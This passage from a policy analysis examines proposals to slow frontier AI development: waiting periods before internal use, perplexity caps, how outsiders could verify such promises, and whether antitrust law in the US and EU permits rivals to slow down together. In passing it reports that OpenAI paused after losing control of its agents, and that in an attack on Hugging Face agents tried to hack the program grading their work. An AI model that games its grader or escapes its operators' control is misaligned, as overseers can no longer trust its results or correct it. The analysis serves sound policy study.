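| Anthropic | Pacing, and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Put off pretraining by at least six weeks, adopted a 14-day waiting period, delayed one model's full internal use and paused general releases of new frontier models |
| OpenAI | Pacing, and limits that depend on measured capability | Paused training of its most capable models in August and September |
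| Google | The direction of Amodei's September essay | Nothing comparable |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's September essay | Nothing comparable |
| Meta | The White House accord, which doesn't call for a slowdown | Nothing comparable |

The two companies that have slowed down did so for different reasons. OpenAI stopped after losing control of its agents, as any responsible company would have to. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because, by its own account, nothing forced it to stop.

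### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement can accelerate because each model helps build the next one faster. If the first new model takes 120 days to build and each model halves the time needed for its successor, the next ones take 60 days, then 30, then 15, and so on. The total never goes above 240 days, however many generations there are. In practice, chips and experiments would set a minimum time for each generation, but progress could still become too fast for people to follow.

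Suppose everyone must wait 60 days before using each model to build the next, and no research happens in the meantime. Ten generations have nine waits between them, so they would take 540 days longer. Amodei described the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. With Anthropic's 14 days, the nine waits would add only 126 days.

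Research doesn't stop during the wait, though, because a company can carry on with its previous model. If research runs at speed a with the old model and b with the new one, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − a/b)

days of work at the new speed. When the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait costs 1.3 days and a 60-day wait costs 5.5. When the new model doubles the speed, the same waits cost 7 and 30 days. So the rule does little between similar models and much more when one model is a big jump over the last, which is also when researchers most need time to study it.

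In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself, but 126 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for.

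Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, did a simpler calculation, assuming that a company would lose control after six more generations and that no progress happened during the waits. On these assumptions, 14-day waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, and 60-day waits would gain 360 days, about the lower end of Amodei's goal. Gould and Bostock's result for 60 days differs mostly because their calculation lets research continue on older models.

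### Where the rule leaks

A longer ban would deal with older models better. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. If a company trains a better model every two months, a 60-day wait would limit its researchers to a model about one behind its newest, while a nine-month wait would limit them to one four or five behind.

A company could also avoid the rule by making small upgrades. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better than the previous model on some agreed scale, a company could make five upgrades of 9% each and end up with a model 54% better without ever having to wait.

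annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second 9% upgrade would then count as an improvement of almost 19%, and the company would have to wait. This proposal also covers versions that a company saves during training, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by using an almost finished model and declaring that training was still under way.

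"Frontier" is also hard to define. Anthropic's promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If OpenAI had a better model, a new Claude could be Anthropic's best and still not advance the industry's frontier. Companies also don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are. A rule that compared each developer's new model with its own earlier ones would avoid both problems. If the rule applied only above a minimum level of capability, it would exempt small developers.

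Research on capabilities is also hard to separate from other work. During the 14 days, a new model could presumably fix faults in Anthropic's computing systems or study how to make models follow instructions, and both could help make the next model more capable. Banning all internal use except safety testing, as annawang proposes, would be easier to check, but Anthropic would have to give up more.

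In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes counting the waiting period only while the public can use the model. He argues that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly can't trust it to build the next one. His rule would also stop leading companies from keeping their best models for internal research, where outsiders can't see what those models do. Under this rule, Anthropic couldn't use its unreleased models for research during its pause on new releases.

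But public access also helps followers, who could train on the new model's outputs for the whole 90 days while the developer wasn't allowed to use the model for its own research. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research, but followers can also distill a model using ordinary programming and mathematics problems.

### A limit on pretraining instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed a limit on the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about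 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Publishing the data revealed OpenAI's progress to competitors, but Pachocki said the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

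A cap on perplexity would cover gains from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee's point that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

But perplexity doesn't measure the effect of the later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents tried to hack the program that graded their work.

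*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. It also shows that a company could get around a limit on perplexity by making its model give the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test would then make the model's perplexity infinite, although the model could still do almost everything. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but an expert might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

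Any cap also leaves an overhang, which is progress that a company has made but not yet used. If researchers find methods worth four months of normal progress during a six-month cap, the company can regain those four months in its next training run after the cap ends. A rival that steals the methods can use them during the cap. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress reduces safety more than the delay improved it. They would prefer to limit research on better training methods as well.

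### What outsiders could check

A promise to slow down is more useful to rivals if they can check whether the company is keeping it. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked how anyone could know that Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might just have finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That may be true, but OpenAI's dismissals in October give staff a reason to keep quiet.

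The table gives rough judgments of how a breach might come to light. Nobody has tested any of these checks on a real slowdown.

| Promise | What a checker would need to see | Who could check | When a breach would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining before January | The jobs running on the main training chips | Embedded evaluators or staff | In days from inside, but perhaps months from outside |
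| No research use of a new model for 14 days | Records of which model did which work | Embedded evaluators | In days with live records, or never if some use goes unrecorded |
| No model below a set perplexity | The model's score on secret text, with its training code and data | A technical auditor | At the next test, or later if the company disguises the result |
| More staff and compute for safety | Staffing and compute records | Evaluators or a regulator | After a few months of records |

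Occasional visits wouldn't be enough to check the first promise. A company with 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could start and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, which is within Anthropic's six weeks. Electricity use wouldn't reveal the run, because the same chips would otherwise be busy with permitted work.

For waiting periods, annawang proposes that developers send an auditor a hash of each new version, which is a short string computed from the model's exact weights. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works, but it changes if even one weight does. The wait would start on the day the auditor receives the hash. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

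A hash proves which model the company registered but not which one it is running. The auditor would also have to take samples from the company's servers and compare them with the registered model, and the company would have to disclose all its servers. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what this requires.

Speed of detection matters because rivals can respond only to cheating they know about, as in the repeated game. Cheating once on a 14-day wait gains a company at most two weeks, so its rivals could tolerate finding out a month later. Secret pretraining could gain it six weeks or more and produce a model that helps build the next one, so rivals would need to find out while the run was still going.

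### Six weeks against a three-month lead

Anthropic's 42-day delay is 45% of the leaders' 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. If followers worked at full speed and didn't depend on Anthropic's work, one such delay would cut that lead to 51 days, and a second to nine.

The pause probably shortens the lead by less than this. If followers rely partly on copying, as in the simple model of a follower three months behind, a leader that stops completely for 42 days loses about 37 days of its lead. Six months after it restarts, its lead is within 11 days of what it was. Anthropic also hasn't stopped completely. It can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning, and its researchers can prepare a better training run for January.

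Amodei assumes a longer lead over Chinese models. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month lead. If he is right about China, Anthropic could wait considerably longer without falling behind Moonshot.

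Anthropic could lose first place to OpenAI much sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November, so a six-week delay could easily decide which company has the best model next spring. Outsiders won't see the effect until then, because the delayed model was still months from release.

The delay is short compared with the time Amodei wants for safety work. Anthropic would need almost nine delays of this length to gain one year.

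### The critics and the replies

After the September essay, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei to a man who is driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposes to slow to 50. After the November essay, he raised the proposed speed to 85. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. It therefore seems indefensible to him that Anthropic decided to adopt 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone.

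In a reply under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley starts from the possibility that stopping could make things worse. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and a rival takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

But stopping might also persuade the others to stop. Suppose a joint halt raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had at least a 57% chance of leading to a joint halt, since 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.57 ≈ 0.80. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is partly about how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and partly about how those rivals would respond. Anthropic's staff have an obvious reason to overestimate how much safer their company is.

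Häggström supports a policy its advocates call SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He lists the writer Scott Alexander as its main critic. He says those who replied to Alexander include Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mowshowitz also thinks American companies are far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that the US government has other ways to hold Chinese developers back. On that view, the Chinese threat doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped at 14 days.

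Competition from OpenAI better explains the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 days Amodei proposes. The Straits Times attributed the gap to pressure on Anthropic to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. Amodei's proposal fits this explanation, since he wants the longer wait only as a law that would also bind his rivals. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

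In September, Sacks, who suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, dared them to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic has since met part of the dare by postponing a training run before any law required it. OpenAI's claim to have slowed down voluntarily is weaker because it paused after a series of accidents.

Other critics suspected that the companies were thinking of their share prices. Amodei's first essay appeared about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility could have attracted buyers. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that spends less on training can also report better profits, at least until a rival overtakes it.

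The timing of the second essay fits this suspicion less well. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, too late to raise the price of the shares it had sold. Putting off its own listing also cost OpenAI money in the short run. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, to $98.85, against an offer price of $83. This suggests that the slowdown didn't put investors off, though one morning's trading proves little.

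The delay would be just as useful if the companies' motives were selfish, but it would be less reliable, because a company that slows down for its own benefit may speed up again when that benefit ends.

### Conditions for joint restraint

In September, the heads of four rival companies said publicly that they would prefer a slower race, which met one condition for cooperation. In a small exchange since then, OpenAI published its pretraining record in November and Anthropic responded with its own in December. Neither can take the information back, so each made a real concession based on the other's behavior.

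The two companies, however, slowed down at different times. OpenAI stopped training its best models in August and September, and Anthropic postponed its training run in November, so each lost ground while its main rival kept going. If both had stopped for the same six weeks, neither would have lost ground to the other, and followers would have had less new work to copy.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes, as its second step, that a developer pause when its own models prove unsafe and, as its third, that other developers pause too. OpenAI paused after its models misbehaved, but no other developer is known to have stopped in response. Amodei asked every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, but Anthropic's own delay began months afterward, and he said no incident had caused the delay.

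The companies also have no common limit. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period and OpenAI has proposed a cap on perplexity, so each could follow its own rule and still accuse the other of racing. No company has said what it would do if a rival broke its promises. Chinese developers, who could gain the most from an American pause, have made no commitments.

Anthropic has to decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining, and so far only Anthropic judges that. If it publishes the standard it used and METR confirms that Anthropic met it, OpenAI and Google will have a definite standard to match.

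## Whether competition law permits rivals to slow down together

A company that slows down by itself doesn't break competition law. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on a common limit, they would be rivals agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and American courts are usually hostile to such agreements.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the act forbids only unreasonable restraints.

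*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal *per se*, or automatically, and the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Most other agreements fall under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, and the companies may then offer a justification. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit, or that the harm outweighed the benefit.

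An agreement to produce less is close to price-fixing, because scarcity raises prices. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily treat it as an agreement to limit output.

AI companies that slowed down would sell as many subscriptions as before, but they would sell older models for longer. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over a similar agreement, in which they had allegedly agreed to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. They settled without a trial. The carmakers' alleged delay harmed public health, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public, but both would involve rivals agreeing on how fast to innovate.

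Judges are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement automatically, so they might well judge a joint AI slowdown under the rule of reason. The companies would then have to show a benefit that the court would recognize.

### Why safety is a weak defense

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason considers only effects on competition, so it didn't examine whether the society was right about low bids. It also held that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, even where safety is at stake.

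In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college sports, it repeated that anyone who wants an exception for a social goal should ask Congress.

If courts accepted safety as a defense, many cartels would claim it, and judges would have to decide how much competition to give up for a given amount of safety. A few lower courts have allowed the defense in limited circumstances. In a case that chiropractors brought against the American Medical Association, a federal appeals court said in 1983 that doctors could defend a boycott by showing that they had a genuine and reasonable concern for patients and couldn't have addressed it with less harm to competition. The association failed to show this and lost.

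AI companies could also defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that safety is part of product quality, since customers want models that behave reliably. That argument works best for faults that hurt the customer. It is hardest to make for the gravest dangers, such as a pandemic or an attack on a stranger's network, because the benefit of preventing them goes mostly to people who never bought the product.

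### From shared tests to an agreed limit

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results and incident reports | Low | Including prices, costs or launch dates |
| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Writing the standard to keep out rivals, or setting dates in it |
| Separate delays at about the same time | Low without an agreement | Private talks beforehand, or promises that depend on rivals |
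| An agreed limit on the pace of development | High | Penalties for companies that break the limit |

These rankings are rough, because no court has ruled on any of these forms of cooperation among AI developers.

Even a low legal risk can discourage companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared regulators. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The article concedes that rivalry also keeps the companies apart. Its writers have a stake in the argument, because their institute advised the sponsors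 of a bill that would create an exemption.

A common standard is less likely to violate competition law if it sets the tests a model must pass and lets each company pass them at its own pace. A rule that nobody may release a model before June limits output, even if it is called a standard.

Each company may lawfully decide on its own to delay, even if it expects the others to delay too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers can't sue merely because rivals behaved alike. They must state facts that suggest an agreement, such as private talks or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A slowdown that hurts the company can look like such conduct. Anthropic's delay in November, while OpenAI kept training, is therefore easier to defend than a delay both companies had begun on the same day, although each would have lost less ground if both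 had delayed.

In the repeated game, companies make restraint stable by promising to hold back if their rivals do, watching for cheating and punishing it. Antitrust lawyers look for the same arrangements in a cartel. Hiring the same auditor doesn't remove the legal risk, because courts have found conspiracies that rivals ran through a go-between.

### The suit against four developers

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

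*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customers in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want a jury trial, an injunction (an order to stop) and triple damages. Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. On this account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other companies' leaders accepted it by endorsing it. The complaint also cites the July statement by employees of frontier companies, and a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

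The customers object to the companies agreeing privately on restraint, which they call a "shortcut." They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to any company slowing down by itself, and they accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Lehane's remark is probably the customers' best evidence, because it shows private contact between rivals. But talks aren't an agreement, and the public endorsements were too vague to show what anyone had accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped training at different times and both released stronger models in November, which helps the defense. The customers would have to show that they would have had even better models without the alleged deal.

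No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December. If the companies ask the court to dismiss it, the judge will have to decide under *Twombly* whether the public statements suggest a real agreement. If the case survives, the customers can demand internal messages, which could reveal far more about the talks than the companies have made public.

Company lawyers worry even about weak cases because the damages could be so large. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, or $12 billion a year, and a jury decides that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less. The loss would be $600 million a year, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. Customers could collect all of it from one company, which couldn't make the others pay a share.

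### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the laboratories. He said this would require the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied, "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption".

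Both can be right, because they were discussing different steps. Altman was talking about starting to build public confidence in OpenAI's safety. A company can admit evaluators, publish test results or postpone its own training without anyone else's agreement. Amodei's second step was a common limit on the rate of progress, which does require an agreement and carries the greatest legal risk. Miller, of the law firm V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

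The complaint treats Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. The first inference is weak, since a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask before making a deal. If courts accepted that inference, companies would have a reason to stop asking.

Federal agencies can't grant the full protection that Amodei seems to want. They can promise not to sue, but only a statute can stop customers and state governments from suing.

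### Ways to make a joint slowdown lawful

| Route | What it needs | Whether it would protect an agreed limit on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | An act of Congress | Yes, if the act covers delays |
| Business review letter | A detailed proposal and a favorable answer from the Justice Department | Only from a suit by the department, which can change its mind |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A notice to the government, and an amendment to cover limits on output | Not as the law stands |
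| Standard-setting body | Open membership and fair procedures | Doubtful, though it could support common tests |
| Regulation | A law or rule that binds each company | Yes, because the companies would be obeying the government |

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July, would create an exemption from competition law. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. The risks include loss of human control, help with weapons, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harm. A joint waiting period before using new models in research could therefore qualify for the exemption.

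Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. This could be hard because a slowdown saves money on training and keeps rivals from pulling ahead, so a customer could argue that profit was a substantial purpose. The department could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

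The bill has two weaknesses. It sets no time limit on a delay, and it keeps the companies' notices secret, so the public might never learn what they had agreed. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing and boycotts among the practices that stay illegal, but in the bill itself that list applies only to sharing information and assistance. For joint delays, the main protection is the test of purpose.

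A business review letter would be simpler. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue. Just Security's article objects that this often takes months, which could use up a three-month lead. But the department can move faster. In 2020 it promised to answer pandemic-related requests within a week.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. To get the limit on damages, companies must notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement. The act could suit a shared laboratory for testing models, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses tied to a specific danger, under a public process with a time limit and regular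 review.

Standard-setting bodies also get some protection from antitrust law, but companies can abuse them. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote down a rival plastic product. They won 394 to 390, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from antitrust law. A body that set safety tests for AI would therefore need independent experts and smaller developers among its voters. The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice because it has no start-ups or small companies among its members.

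Regulation is the most secure route under competition law. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, no company would have to agree with a rival about anything. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit joint appeals to the government. A law could also bind developers that would never join a voluntary deal.

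Informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt rivals from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known about it and gone along with it. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories no immunity if they use their meetings to agree on a pace of development.

### The argument over an exemption

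Opponents of an exemption doubt that the companies mainly want it for safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington offers real leadership. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together outside antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition.

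The economic worry is sound, because rivals that slow down together can gain at their customers' expense. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training only to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve that spending, each saves $5 billion and neither loses customers to the other, but customers get worse models for the same price. An outsider could therefore find it hard to tell a real safety agreement from a cartel. Formal models of the race in which joint restraint leaves everyone better off include the companies' payoffs and the shared danger, but usually omit what customers lose.

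Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, also objects to incumbents writing the rules. A private agreement would let them do so without a legislature. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration similarly accuses the companies of wanting to protect their position.

That charge fits some agreements better than others. If the leaders all train more slowly, followers get closer to them, so the agreement weakens their lead. But if they agree to keep their best models for their own research, followers have less to copy and may fall further behind. According to Just Security's article, coordinated limits on early access could delay Chinese developers in this way, and the law should let companies agree on them. The July bill would allow both kinds of agreement. Congress could answer much of Gomez's objection by protecting only agreements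 that any developer may join, that expire after a few months, and that also restrict how the companies use their models internally.

Supporters reply that the alternative may be no coordination. A recent executive order asks companies to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. If several companies would prefer to give 90 days, but none wants to fall two months behind the others, they need to agree on the longer period, and antitrust law may stop them. Supporters also point to cybersecurity, where the government said in 2014 that sharing information about threats was lawful, but companies remained unsure, so Congress passed an exemption the next year.

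But that exemption covered information and assistance, which do far less harm to competition than a joint delay. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, and one noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the developers had shown that they wouldn't protect the public on their own.

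The case for protecting shared tests and warnings is strong, since they do customers little harm. An exemption for agreements on the pace of development is harder to justify while the companies alone would set the limit and judge whether they had kept to it. Such an exemption would be a reasonable stopgap if Congress can't pass a binding rule, but Hawley's refusal and the administration's hostility make it unlikely soon.

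### The European Union

An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

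EU law gives companies somewhat more room to argue that an agreement's benefits justify it. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if the companies can prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The EU's highest court has also allowed some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but in 2023 it ruled out that defense for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

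The maximum fine for breaking EU competition law is 10% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer could therefore face a larger fine for agreeing with its rivals to slow down than for neglecting its safety duties under the Act.
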